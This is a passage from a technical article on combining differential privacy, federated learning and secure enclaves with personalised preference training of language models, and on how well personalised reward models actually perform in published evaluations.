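A vendor's claim of "differential privacy" means little without the value of ε and the unit it covers. NIST warns that a lack of standards makes the technique harder to use well. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, March 2025) explains how to judge such claims.

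### Randomised response and its conflict with personalisation

Randomised response is the simplest private method. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. When Tom picks one of two emails, his phone reports his true choice with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite choice otherwise. At ε = 1, p is 0.73. Tom can plausibly deny any report, and the company never holds his true answer. Researchers call this local differential privacy. In the central version, the company holds the true answers and adds noise to what it publishes, which takes less noise but requires people to trust the company.

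The company can still learn what people want on average. If 60% of users prefer the short email, the share of reports favouring it will be about 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.269, or 54.6%. The company knows p, so it can work backwards:

(0.546 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = 0.60

With 10,000 users, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, compared with 1 point if everyone had reported truthfully.

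Suppose that each user makes ten choices and that all ten must share a total ε of 1. Each choice gets 0.1, so the phone reports it truthfully with probability 0.525. A company with a million users can still estimate the average preference to within about 0.6 percentage points. But suppose Mia picks the shorter email all ten times. If the company goes by the majority of her reports, and tosses a coin when they tie, it will identify her preference only 56% of the time.

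Mia's phone could do better by inferring that she likes short emails and using the whole privacy budget to report that one fact. The company would then be right about it 73% of the time. If the company starts with no idea of her taste, no method can beat that, because ε = 1 limits any observer to 73%. A report on formality would have to share the same budget. A strong person-level guarantee against the company therefore prevents it from knowing Mia's tastes well enough to personalise her replies on its own servers.

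### Adding noise to training

Most private training of neural networks uses DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary training computes a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to fit the data better, and takes a small step. DP-SGD limits how much any record can affect that step:

1. Pick a random batch of B records.
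2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each record.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C until its length is C.
4. Add up the gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
5. Divide by B and update the weights.
6. Repeat, keeping a running total of the privacy cost.

The update is

w_new = w − η × (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

where η is the step size and ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient. Suppose the limit is 1 and Tom's email has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5. The system shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). However unusual his email is, it can't move the total by more than 1, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size. Choosing batches at random lowers the cost further, because an observer can't be sure that Tom's email was in any particular batch. To protect everything Tom contributed, the developer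 can apply the limit to all his records together instead of to each one.

Large models make the noise a serious problem. If σ and C are both 1, the noise added to 3 billion weights has a length of about 55,000, while the sum of 64 shortened gradients has a length of at most 64. Training can still make progress because most of the noise falls in directions that barely affect the model's output. Training only an adapter of 4.2 million numbers reduces the length of the noise to about 2,000. Larger batches also help because they increase the useful total without increasing the noise.

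DP-SGD can work poorly for preferences. Jiang and colleagues used it with DPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on HH at ε = 16. The trained model favoured the reply the rater had chosen in 55% of test comparisons, compared with 64% without privacy protection. Training also took six times as long, mainly because the system had to handle each record's gradient separately.

An earlier experiment, in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025), reported much better results using DP-AdamW instead of the basic DP-SGD update. DP-AdamW is a private version of AdamW, the optimiser that developers normally use for language models, which adjusts the step size for each weight using a running record of its past gradients. A Llama model of 8 billion parameters trained with DPO and DP-AdamW at ε = 3 had an average reward-model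 score of 1.88 on 300 prompts, compared with 1.69 for DP-SGD.

The DP-AdamW figures are questionable, and the stated epsilons need an independent check. The score at ε = 3 was slightly higher than the score without privacy, and the score at ε = 1 was lower than at ε = 0, where the model should learn nothing from the data. The published algorithm also clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of each record's gradient, which allows one record to change the result by up to twice the clipping limit. The paper also describes two different ways of adding up the privacy loss.

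### Protecting only the preference

If the prompts and replies really are public, a method can add noise only to the raters' choices. The obvious way, applying randomised response to the choices and then training as usual, biases the training. In DPO, each comparison pushes the model towards the chosen reply with a strength, ψ, between 0 and 1 that depends on how far the model currently favours the other reply. Suppose ψ is 0.5. At ε = 1, randomised response gives a push of 0.5 in the right direction 73% of the time and in the wrong direction 27% of the time, so the average push is only 0.23.

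PrivDPO, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, corrects this. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies changes only the direction and strength of the push, so PrivDPO needs to randomise only one number:

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

In the example, the push becomes 1.08 in either the right or the wrong direction, with the same probabilities as before. The average is 0.73 × 1.08 − 0.27 × 1.08, which is 0.5, the same as without privacy. Individual pushes are noisier, but the errors tend to cancel within a batch. PrivDPO doesn't need separate gradients for each record either, so it takes about as long as ordinary DPO.

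At ε = 1, PrivDPO lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on Qwen2.5-3B, while plain randomised response lost 4.5 points. Jiang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, which reached 65.2% accuracy at ε = 0.5 with PrivDPO and 55.5% with randomised response. Reply quality varied more between models than accuracy did. At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 picked PrivDPO's replies over ordinary DPO's 48.7% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B but only 40.2% of the time for Pythia, an older model of similar size.

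PrivDPO also made the model leak less. After ordinary DPO, an attacker could guess raters' choices in the training data 7 to 10 percentage points better than the model's general knowledge of preferences would explain. With PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, that advantage was below 1 point on all three datasets. The formal guarantee covers only a single choice used once in training. Each further pass through the data adds another ε to the privacy loss bound, and Jiang and colleagues leave protecting all of a person's choices to future work.

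Rankings need more noise than single choices. Chen and colleagues reduce the amount by having the user's device release less information. The device ranks eight replies but sends only a noisy version of the top four, without their order. It gives the replies scores of 3.5, 2.5 and so on down to −3.5, and picks a set of four with a probability proportional to

e^(ε × total score / 4)

The true top four total 8. Swapping the fourth and fifth replies lowers the total to 7, so at ε = 1 the device picks that set 78% as often as the correct one. Swapping the best and worst replies lowers it to 1, and the device picks that set 17% as often as the correct one. Most errors therefore affect replies near the middle, where a mistake matters least. Randomised response would mislabel every reply with the same probability, 38%.

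This improved on randomised response at every ε tested, though usually by only one to three points. Privacy reduced the larger model's performance less than the smaller one's. The users were simulated with a reward model's scores, so no rankings came from people. The guarantee is also narrow, because it hides only one reply's position in one ranking. If every position in ten rankings could differ, the worst-case total ε would be 70.

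Qi and colleagues applied label protection to the World Values Survey. They trained models to predict a region's typical answer to each question and compared randomised response with DP-SGD. Randomised response did better, but its best result came at ε = 16. With four possible answers, that setting changes fewer than one label in a million. There were only 1,500 labels, so the training was effectively not private.

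In a second, more informative test, Qi and colleagues used survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA to measure how closely a model's answers matched the spread of human opinion. At ε = 1, randomised response achieved 39% of the improvement that training without privacy protection produced, rising to 96% at ε = 5.

Another weakness of the World Values Survey guarantee is that it covers one label at a time, while the training data contained 20 rewordings of each question, all with the same answer. The paper describes the noise as applying to each record. If the noise is drawn independently for each rewording, someone who saw all 20 noisy labels could often recover the true answer by taking the most common label.

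The table compares these results with those of the same models trained without privacy. The epsilons can't be compared with one another because they cover different things.

| Method | Model | What ε covers | ε | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-AdamW with DPO | Llama, 8B | One comparison | 3 | Score of 1.88 | Score of 1.87 |
| PrivDPO | Qwen2.5-3B | One choice | 1 | 63.6% accuracy | 64.8% accuracy |
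| Noisy top half of a ranking | Mistral-7B | One reply's position in one ranking | 1 | 85.3% average win rate | 87.1% average win rate |
| Randomised response on survey answers | Qwen3.5-9B | One regional answer | 16 | Error of 8.9% of the scale | Error of 9.2% of the scale |

None of these guarantees covers a whole person.

### Private synthetic data

A developer can also use private data to produce artificial comparisons and train on those instead. Once the artificial data satisfies differential privacy, any number of models can use it without further privacy loss. Gao and Yang (2026) propose one such method, DPPrefSyn, in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*.

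DPPrefSyn first turns each private comparison into a list of numbers that describes how the chosen reply differs from the rejected one. It compresses each list to 20 numbers and sorts the comparisons into five groups with similar preferences, adding noise at both stages. It then uses DP-SGD to fit a small reward model for each group. The models share the same features, but each has its own weights.

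To create a new comparison, DPPrefSyn takes a public prompt and has a language model write five replies. It then picks one of the groups at random, with probability proportional to its size, and marks the reply that scores highest for that group as chosen and the one that scores lowest as rejected. The new dataset contains no private text.

Gao and Yang used this data to train Pythia-2.8B for the kind of requests found in HH. At ε = 2, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's replies 56.48% of the time over those that HH's raters had chosen. The figure for "fine-tuning on real data" was 37.02%, so artificial data seems to beat real data by a wide margin. The real-data model was also trained with DP-SGD at ε = 2, so both figures include the effect of privacy protection. That protection lowered the real-data figure only slightly, from 38.72%.

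Most of the gap probably comes from the quality of the replies. HH's replies came from older models, while DPPrefSyn's came from LLaMA-7B-chat, which had already gone through preference training. Imitating the preferred replies alone took the model to 55.2% with the artificial data and 31.5% with the real data. Training on the comparisons added only 1.3 points with the artificial data and 5.5 with the real data.

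A control experiment on another dataset, OpenAssistant, supports this explanation. Private training on real data had a win rate of 6.1% at ε = 4, compared with 11.9% for DPPrefSyn. When Gao and Yang gave the real-data method replies from the same LLaMA model, its win rate rose to 9.5%, closing 59% of the gap. Changing the model that writes the replies can also reverse the result. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote them, DPPrefSyn lost to private training on real data by about 3 points on two of the three models tested.

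DPPrefSyn protected the private records well in practice. Attackers trying to tell whether a comparison was in the private data scored about 0.51 at ε = 4, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 for DP-SGD on real data. The algorithm uses the exact size of each group, which depends on private data, but the proof doesn't count this as a privacy loss. Adding noise to five totals would fix this with little downside.

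DPPrefSyn's privacy guarantee again covers one comparison rather than one person. The method also groups comparisons, not people, so the artificial data doesn't record which preferences belong to the same person. The data can help teach a model what people in general disagree about, but not what Mia wants.

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a related approach that Apple uses in its products. Apple writes artificial emails and sends numerical summaries of them to the devices of users who have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the summaries with a few of the user's recent emails and reports which artificial email is closest, with noise added. Apple learns which artificial emails are most realistic without receiving the real ones.

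### Keeping the personal part on the device

Privacy conflicts with personalisation because a company wants to know something about one person. The conflict largely disappears if the company learns only the shared reward features and Mia's phone learns her weights. Each person has little influence on the shared features, so the noise needed to hide that influence is small enough to tolerate. If a training step averages 10,000 people's contributions, and the noise added to their sum is the size of the largest contribution one person can make, the noise in the average is a ten-thousandth of that size. Mia's weights depend on her alone, but they need no noise if they never leave her phone.

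Thonet and colleagues cite privacy as an advantage of training a separate model for each user, since the person's choices can stay on the device where the training happens. The shared part of their method, FaST, uses no private choices. A phone can easily fit the weights, which takes only a small logistic regression, but computing the features of each reply requires a language model. Their experiments tested how well FaST predicts preferences, not how well it runs on a phone.

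Even if Tom's weights stay on his phone, his request has to leave it when a large model in a data centre writes his email. The data centre could send back several drafts and let the phone pick one using his weights, so the company would see his request but not his preferences. Hiding the request as well requires either a model small enough to run on the phone or a protected server.

### Federated learning

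A company can learn shared features without collecting everyone's data by using federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2016. The server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back only the change in the weights. The server averages the changes, updates the model and repeats the process with another group.

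Google adopted federated learning for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard et al., 2018) describes training a small model to suggest the next word. Phones took part only while they were charging, idle and on an unmetered network. The model predicted users' words better than one Google had trained on its servers, because it learned from what people actually typed.

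The model updates that phones send can reveal the data used to compute them. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that someone with a gradient can search for the text or image that would have produced it, and sometimes recover the original exactly. Federated learning alone therefore offers much less privacy than the phrase "your data never leaves your phone" suggests.

Secure aggregation hides the individual changes from the server. Suppose Ana's phone needs to send 3 and Tom's needs to send 5. The phones first agree on a secret random number, such as 40. Ana's phone adds it and sends 43, while Tom's subtracts it and sends −35. The server can't work out either original number, but it can add the two it receives to get 8, the correct total. Real systems do this for every number and every pair of phones in a group, and can recover if some phones drop out.

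The total can still reveal something about an unusual member of the group, so a strong guarantee also needs noise. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu and colleagues report that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees. Google states them in a different unit, but they convert to an ε of roughly 4 to 16 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. That is weak by the standard of ε = 1, but it protects everything a device contributed to a model, which is far more than a single choice. A phone that helps train several models loses some privacy each time. Only two of the models described in the paper also used secure aggregation.

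Google has also deployed a model split into shared and personal parts. *Federated Reconstruction* (Singhal and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender system for a mobile keyboard in which each phone computes its user's weights from local data. The phone holds those weights fixed while it computes an update to the shared features, sends only that update, and discards the weights, which it can recompute when needed. The update still depends on the user's weights, so it can leak information unless the system adds secure aggregation or noise.

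These keyboard models had a few million parameters. Sending a language model with 3 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take 6 GB per phone per round. A rank-8 adapter of 8.4 MB is much more practical to send, but the phone must still be able to run the whole model to train the adapter.

### Training on the device

A phone can also learn for its own user without contributing to a shared model. Apple's *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes a system in which devices adapt to their users locally, and Apple uses reports from many devices to choose settings such as how quickly they adapt. The reports are about how well the settings worked, but they come from private data, so they need protection too.

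Apple's phones already run a language model of about 3 billion parameters and swap in adapters of tens of megabytes for tasks such as summarising. Apple trains these adapters itself and gives every user the same ones. This shows that a phone can store and switch adapters, but not that it can train a good one from a few of Tom's emails.

On-device learning moves the risk to the device. Anyone who can unlock Tom's phone may be able to read his stored preferences, and an unencrypted backup would expose them to the backup company. An adapter trained on his emails may also have memorised some of them, so it needs the same protection as the emails. People who receive his replies can also see how he likes to write.

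### Secure enclaves in the cloud

Some models are too large for any phone and have to run on a server. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a server that keeps data encrypted in memory and shuts out even the company that runs the server. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a statement identifying the software that is running. Before sending a request, the phone checks this statement and then encrypts the request so that only that software can read it.

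Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a system built on similar principles, using Apple's own server chips. Apple publishes the software its servers run for outside researchers to inspect, and a phone will not send data to a server running anything else. A separate company relays each request to hide the user's internet address. The server deletes the request after answering it, and Apple's staff cannot log in to read it. In 2025, Meta described a comparable system for summarising WhatsApp messages, and Google announced one for running its Gemini models.

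Because Apple's servers keep no user data, they can't learn a user's tastes over time. Tom's phone has to store his profile or weights and send the relevant parts with each request. This fits the split between shared and personal parts, though a detailed profile makes every request more sensitive.

Enclaves can also support shared learning. Google has described a system for Gboard in which phones encrypt data under rules that let a server's enclave decrypt it only to run approved software. That software adds noise before releasing a result. Adding noise in the enclave requires much less of it than randomising every phone's report, and users don't have to trust Google's staff with the raw data.

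Users must still trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel's and AMD's protected environments. With those keys, an attacker could fake the signed statement that phones rely on. The attack requires physical access to the server, which is difficult for an outsider but not for whoever runs the data centre. Software errors can also expose data, and the timing and size of a request may reveal information even when its contents stay secret.

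An enclave protects data only while the server is processing it. If a company trained a model on Tom's emails inside an enclave and then released the model, the model could still repeat an email word for word. To reduce that risk, the training would also need differential privacy.

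## Does personalisation help when it is measured?

Personalised reward models clearly beat a shared one when users disagree sharply and supply plenty of data. When real people supply only a dozen or so comparisons each, personalisation raises or lowers scores by no more than a few points in most tests. A system that predicts someone's choices well may still not write replies that suit them better.

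Most papers test only prediction, meaning whether the system can pick which of two existing replies a person preferred. This test is easy to run and gives a clear score. But a user who needs an email wants the system to write a new one, and it is much harder to score how well that email suits them.

### Predicting choices with plenty of data

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on P-SOUPS, TL;DR and Personal-LLM, the three datasets whose room for personalisation they had measured. The reward models started from LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from 2023. A reward-model version of P-RLHF, which learns an embedding for each user and shares the rest of the network, performed best. The simplest personalised method, which trained a separate reward model on each user's comparisons, came second, and P-RLHF beat it by up to 6%. Where users disagreed strongly, the gap between the best and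 worst methods reached 36%.

Sharing data between users hurt the Personal-LLM user whose preferences usually differ from the majority vote. The separate model did well for this user, the shared reward model did badly, and P-RLHF only partly recovered the user's preferences. So although P-RLHF had a higher average, it worked less well than the separate model for the person who most needed personalisation.

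Separate models also need far more data than most people will supply. Each of Dong and colleagues' datasets contains 53,000 to 333,000 samples from at most eight users. When Rezk and colleagues fitted a small separate network to each new user in PRISM, which has little data per person, the networks predicted 49.7% of choices correctly, no better than chance.

Group Preference Optimization, the transformer that learns to predict a preference from earlier ones, worked best for new users in Dong and colleagues' tests. With 30 to 300 comparisons per person, it came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on the full data. Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on the shared model. However, the new users were simulated and came only from Personal-LLM. On P-SOUPS, Group Preference Optimization failed to learn individual tastes even for users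 in its training data, and more data didn't help.

With very little data, personalisation can make predictions worse. Barreto and colleagues tested their reward-feature model on simulated users. It correctly predicted 54.8% of a user's choices after one comparison, 58.9% after five, 70.5% after ten and 76.6% after thirty. The shared model predicted 62.6% with no data from the user, so it was more accurate than the personalised model for a user who had supplied five comparisons. Real people would probably need to supply more comparisons than simulated users before personalisation helped, because real people contradict themselves.

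### Conflicting results on PRISM

Rezk and colleagues trained reward models on 1,232 PRISM participants and tested them on 139 others. Those 139 had made an average of 14.5 comparisons each, which had to cover both fitting and testing. All the reward models started from the same small language model, with 0.5 billion parameters. The main results used one test comparison per person to reduce computation, and an appendix gives the accuracy on all the test comparisons.

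| Reward model | One comparison per person | All test comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| Separate network per user | 52.8% | 49.7% |

The shared model scored highest on both sets, leading PReF by 3.6 points on the smaller set and 1.8 points on the full one. The 77.9% is a poor guide to how predictable people are, because it comes from only 139 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 7 points. Every method also scored higher on the smaller set, so its comparisons were probably easier than the rest.

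How a developer builds the shared model can matter more than whether it is personalised. Rezk and colleagues tried a second shared model, which averages its score over every word of a reply instead of scoring the reply once at the end. It reached 59.2% on the full set, below four of the personalised models. If this version had been the baseline, personalisation would have appeared to work on PRISM.

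Rezk and colleagues altered PReF so that it could score single replies, and trained LoRe without the large existing reward model that its inventors build on. Both changes may have lowered these personalised methods' scores. However, LoRe's published code doesn't reproduce its reported PRISM accuracy, because of a known problem in how it prepares the data.

Other teams found gains of little more than 1 point on PRISM with Meta Reward Modeling and VRF. The figures for LoRe and FSPO are much higher but unconfirmed. Without them, the results range from a clear loss to a gain of about 1 point, which is too little to show that personalisation helps people who supply so few comparisons.

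Personalisation did much better in Rezk and colleagues' test on TL;DR, where PAL predicted 87.0% of choices and LoRe 82.6%, compared with 73.7% for the shared model. Dong and colleagues had found almost no benefit on a dataset of the same name, but they used the actual choices of five raters who mostly agreed. Rezk and colleagues' version is close to ideal for a personalised model, because users differ in simple two-way style preferences and there are about 2,100 comparisons from each of ten training users and 100 from each new user.

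### From predicting choices to steering text

A reward model that predicts Tom's choices still has to influence what the language model writes. Rezk and colleagues used reward-guided decoding and introduced a measure called policy accuracy to test whether the guidance favours the text the user prefers. Each word in a finished reply is scored by its log probability plus the weighted reward, and the scores are added up. Policy accuracy is the share of reply pairs in which the reply the user preferred has the higher total.

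On TL;DR, LoRe's accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.6% for the reward model alone to 81% for guided decoding. The accuracy of the separate networks fell from 76.8% to between 50% and 55%, and that of the shared model fell from 73.7% to about 60%. The language model without a reward model scored between 62% and 65%, so most of the reward models made its ranking worse.

Rezk and colleagues summarise the mismatch with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two measures agree about which method is better, across all pairs of methods. Tau is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. On TL;DR, tau was 0.31 with the smallest language model, which means that the better reward model also steered better in about 66% of pairs. With the two larger models, tau was 0.08 (about 54% of pairs) and 0.09. On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29.

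These figures are imprecise because only eight methods on TL;DR have both scores. With so few methods, two unrelated measures could easily produce a tau of about 0.3 in either direction. The results rule out a near-perfect match, but the true relationship could still be moderate.

Policy accuracy may also penalise long replies. In the published formulas, the unguided model's score is an average per word, while the guided score is a total. Suppose the language model gives the words in each of two emails an average log probability of −1. A 40-word email then totals −40 and a 200-word email totals −200, so the reward has to offset a difference of 160 before the longer email can score higher. Averaging would give both emails −1. Some reward models may therefore look worse than no guidance partly because the guided score is not averaged over length.

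### Comparing the output with what people wrote

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing replies. To test new text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and paper titles. The system writes a title from an abstract, and the team compares it with the author's own. They used data from 485 authors for training and 126 others for testing.

The main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If the author's title is "Learning personal taste from few examples" and the system writes "Learning user taste from small data", three of the six words match and the score is 50 out of 100. "Estimating individual preferences with little data" would score 0, although it means nearly the same thing and the author might have liked it better. The top-scoring text can also differ between similar measures of overlap. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma and colleagues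 had a language model write 64 drafts for each request and scored them with ROUGE-L, which rewards shared words in the same order, and BLEU, which counts shared phrases. The same draft scored highest on both measures only 12% to 37% of the time.

On Pref-LaMP, a language model with 7 billion parameters scored 45.5 without guidance from a reward model. It scored 45.97 when guided by LoRe and 45.96 when guided by the shared reward model, although LoRe ranked only 65.6% of title pairs correctly and the shared model 85.0%. The two guided scores are so close that the reward models may hardly have changed the text.

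A more basic problem with the ranking test on Pref-LaMP is that it mostly measures something other than personal taste. Each pair consists of a paper's real title and the title of another paper with a similar abstract. The second title is wrong for any author, so a model can often choose correctly by matching the topic. That would explain how a shared model gets 85% of pairs right without knowing anything about the author. It also means that we can learn little about personal taste from the weak link between ranking and writing on Pref-LaMP.

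Rezk and colleagues also show why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate text that it helped produce. GenARM, a shared reward model designed to guide text word by word, scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 100% of the time when the language model had 3 billion parameters. But the guided titles had a lower ROUGE-1 score, 43.3 compared with 44.9. Guided decoding searches for text that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model's scores would be just as high if it were wrong about the user.

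### Do examples in the prompt work?

Rezk and colleagues got the best results on Pref-LaMP with the simplest method, which was to put eight earlier examples from the abstract's author in the prompt, chosen either at random or by similarity to the new abstract. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores.

| Language model | No examples | Best reward model | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
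| 0.5B parameters | 40.3 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5B | 43.8 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3B | 44.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 45.5 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

This seems to contradict two earlier tests. Dong and colleagues retrieved three of a user's past choices and gave them to a 7B model, which predicted new choices with close to chance accuracy. Barreto and colleagues gave ten choices to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and neither did better than chance.

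Dong and colleagues blame the weakness of their language model, and the table partly supports this explanation. Examples made the smallest model's titles worse but improved the larger models' titles, with greater gains for larger models. Dong and colleagues' model was as large as the best one in the table, but it was older and received three examples instead of eight. But weakness can't explain Barreto and colleagues' result, because they used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were far more capable than any model in the table.

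Another possible explanation is that the tastes in Barreto and colleagues' test were artificial, including a preference about the proportion of vowels in a reply. To check this, they created a user who always preferred the reply that GPT-4 rated more helpful. Gemini predicted this user's choices correctly 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o scored 63.9% with ten. Scores were higher with this more natural taste, but adding examples still did not improve them.

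The wording of the prompt may explain why. Barreto and colleagues told the models to act as an impartial judge, evaluate the quality of the replies and be as objective as possible. They presented the user's past choices as ratings that would help the models understand the task, and never asked them to predict what this particular person would choose. A model that followed these instructions would set the user's tastes aside, and the researchers suspect that the models relied on their own judgement. Repeating the test with a prompt that asks for a prediction would take little effort, and until someone does, the result is weak evidence that capable models can't learn tastes from examples.

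The difference between ranking and writing explains less than one might expect. With examples in the prompt, Rezk and colleagues' smallest model ranked 69.5% of title pairs correctly, well above chance, but wrote worse titles than it did without examples. Dong and colleagues and Barreto and colleagues found the opposite, probably because matching a title to a topic wasn't enough to rank their pairs.

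It is also unclear how much of the gain on Pref-LaMP comes from matching an author's personal style. From eight examples, a model can learn what research titles look like in general as well as how one author writes them. Similar examples beat random ones by 1.5 points with a 7B model, perhaps because an author's closest earlier papers contain technical terms that recur in the new title. Rezk and colleagues don't report a test with titles by other authors in the same field, which would separate these effects from personal style.

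Training a model to use examples may matter as much as its size. FSPO does this for preferences, and real people liked the replies from its 3-billion-parameter model. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does it for writing style. It trains models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to reason about one or a few samples of a person's writing, then score how closely a new text matches them. The paper reports that these models outperform others of similar size and match much larger ones.

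The PersRM-R1 tests use real writing by people who were not in the training data, which makes them more natural than Barreto and colleagues' tests. But the main test has 334 pairs from five authors, and a second test on unfamiliar kinds of writing, such as blogs and interviews, has three authors. Both tests measure how people write, which can differ from what they like to read. Someone who writes rambling messages may still want short answers from an assistant.

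Examples in the prompt are the sensible first choice when a capable model has to write in a user's own style. They require no training, and on Pref-LaMP they beat methods that required a great deal of it. The case for them is weaker when the user wants advice or explanations, because the user isn't the author and there is no reference text to imitate.

### Can a ranking test predict good writing?

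*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a ranking test designed to measure personalisation. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with a list of what that person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to follow the list and one to avoid it. For meeting the person's needs, human raters gave the answers that followed the list an average of at least 4.84 out of 5, and the others less than 1.5. They rated both kinds highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the answers that followed the list scored somewhat higher.

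Among the fairly recent general-purpose models tested, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 72.4% to 75.9% of the time, depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.3% to 73.6%, and GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% to 70.9%. The models received no information about the user, so these scores show how far one person's wishes overlap with what most people want, not how well the models personalise. Some of the score may come from style, since a classifier that only counted words such as "the" and "of" scored 61% to 65%.

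When Gemini 3 Flash received the person's list, it chose correctly at least 97.8% of the time. General reward models became less accurate when they were given the person's past questions instead. Their accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first used those questions to guess the list. The assistants in MemPABench also had difficulty inferring preferences from past sessions. Current models seem much better at applying a clearly stated preference than at inferring one.

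Ma and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts good writing by using each of six shared reward models in two ways. In one test, the reward model picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model. In the other, its scores were used to train that language model by reinforcement learning. A larger model then checked the resulting answers against each person's list. The researchers compared how the six reward models ranked on the benchmark with how they ranked in each test, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, it was between 0.03 and 0.14.

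Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark faithfully predicts how well a reward model will steer. With six, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The benchmark correctly identified InternLM2-7B as the best reward model, which came first in both tests, but it ranked InternLM2-1.8B last when that model came second in both.

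The training test has another weakness. Ma and colleagues trained the models without the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, and some got much worse. On arts questions, the untrained model met 12.3% of the requirements by the judge's score, but only 0.7% after training with InternLM2-20B as the reward model. The ranking of the reward models may therefore depend both on how well each one recognises a good answer and on how easily a language model can exploit it.

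### Would a stranger's data work as well?

A system can choose better text without learning anything about the user. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, from the same group, Ma and colleagues first measured how much a reply could improve by selecting among drafts. A language model read the user's profile and wrote 64 drafts, and the researchers found the one closest to the person's real text. The best general reward model captured at most 23% of the possible gain, and under 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On long answers to questions, its choice was no better than a random draft. The possible gain is somewhat inflated, because the draft that shares the most words with the real text does so partly by luck.

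The paper's own small ranking model did better on all nine datasets. On three datasets of product and business recommendations, the paper also compares it with six personalised methods, including PAL, VPL, PReF and LoRe. Group Preference Optimization scored highest, about 0.005 above the small ranking model on a ROUGE-L scale from 0 to 1. VPL roughly tied with the small model, and the others did worse.

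Ma and colleagues then gave each user another user's fitted weights or examples. The score changed by no more than 0.0008 for any method they had trained, including their own. The systems had learned what a good explanation looks like in each dataset, but almost nothing specific to the individual. Ma and colleagues argue that the personalisation had already happened when the language model read the user's profile and wrote the drafts. That may be right, but they made the swap only at the selection stage. Testing the explanation would also require generating the drafts from another user's profile.

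Testing the system with another user's data is an easy control to run and should be standard. If Mia's replies are just as good when the system uses Ana's data, the system has improved for everyone and hasn't learned Mia's taste.

### What a convincing test would need

In a convincing test, real people would judge replies to their own requests without knowing which system wrote them. Each person would compare a reply based on their own data with one based on another person's data, and with one from a shared model trained on the same amount of data.

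The researchers would also need to ask people to judge some of the same pairs again a few days later, to find out how much their inconsistency limits the possible improvement. Inconsistency also makes real gains look smaller. Suppose the personalised reply truly suits people better in 60% of cases, and they pick the reply that suits them 80% of the time. The personalised reply will then win only 56% of the votes (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). Detecting that reliably takes about 540 independent judgements, and more if each person supplies many of them, because one person's judgements tend to be alike. PReF's 28 volunteers made 420 judgements in total.

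Researchers should also report how performance changes with the amount of data, starting from a user's first choice. An average taken at 30 comparisons doesn't show how well a method works for someone who makes five. To identify the users a method fails, researchers need enough test judgements from each person to tell whether a poor result is due to chance.

Dong, Rezk, Barreto, Ma and their colleagues worked with fixed datasets, so their results can't show whether personalisation still helps after months of use. A field trial could randomly assign people to a personalised assistant or a shared one and record how much they rewrite its drafts before sending them. Giving Tom a stranger's profile could expose the stranger's private life, so the control group might use the average weights of all users instead. Fewer edits could mean that Tom had given up correcting the drafts, so the researchers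 could also ask him every few weeks to compare a personalised draft with a shared one, without telling him which is which.

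## What can go wrong when a system fits itself to one person?

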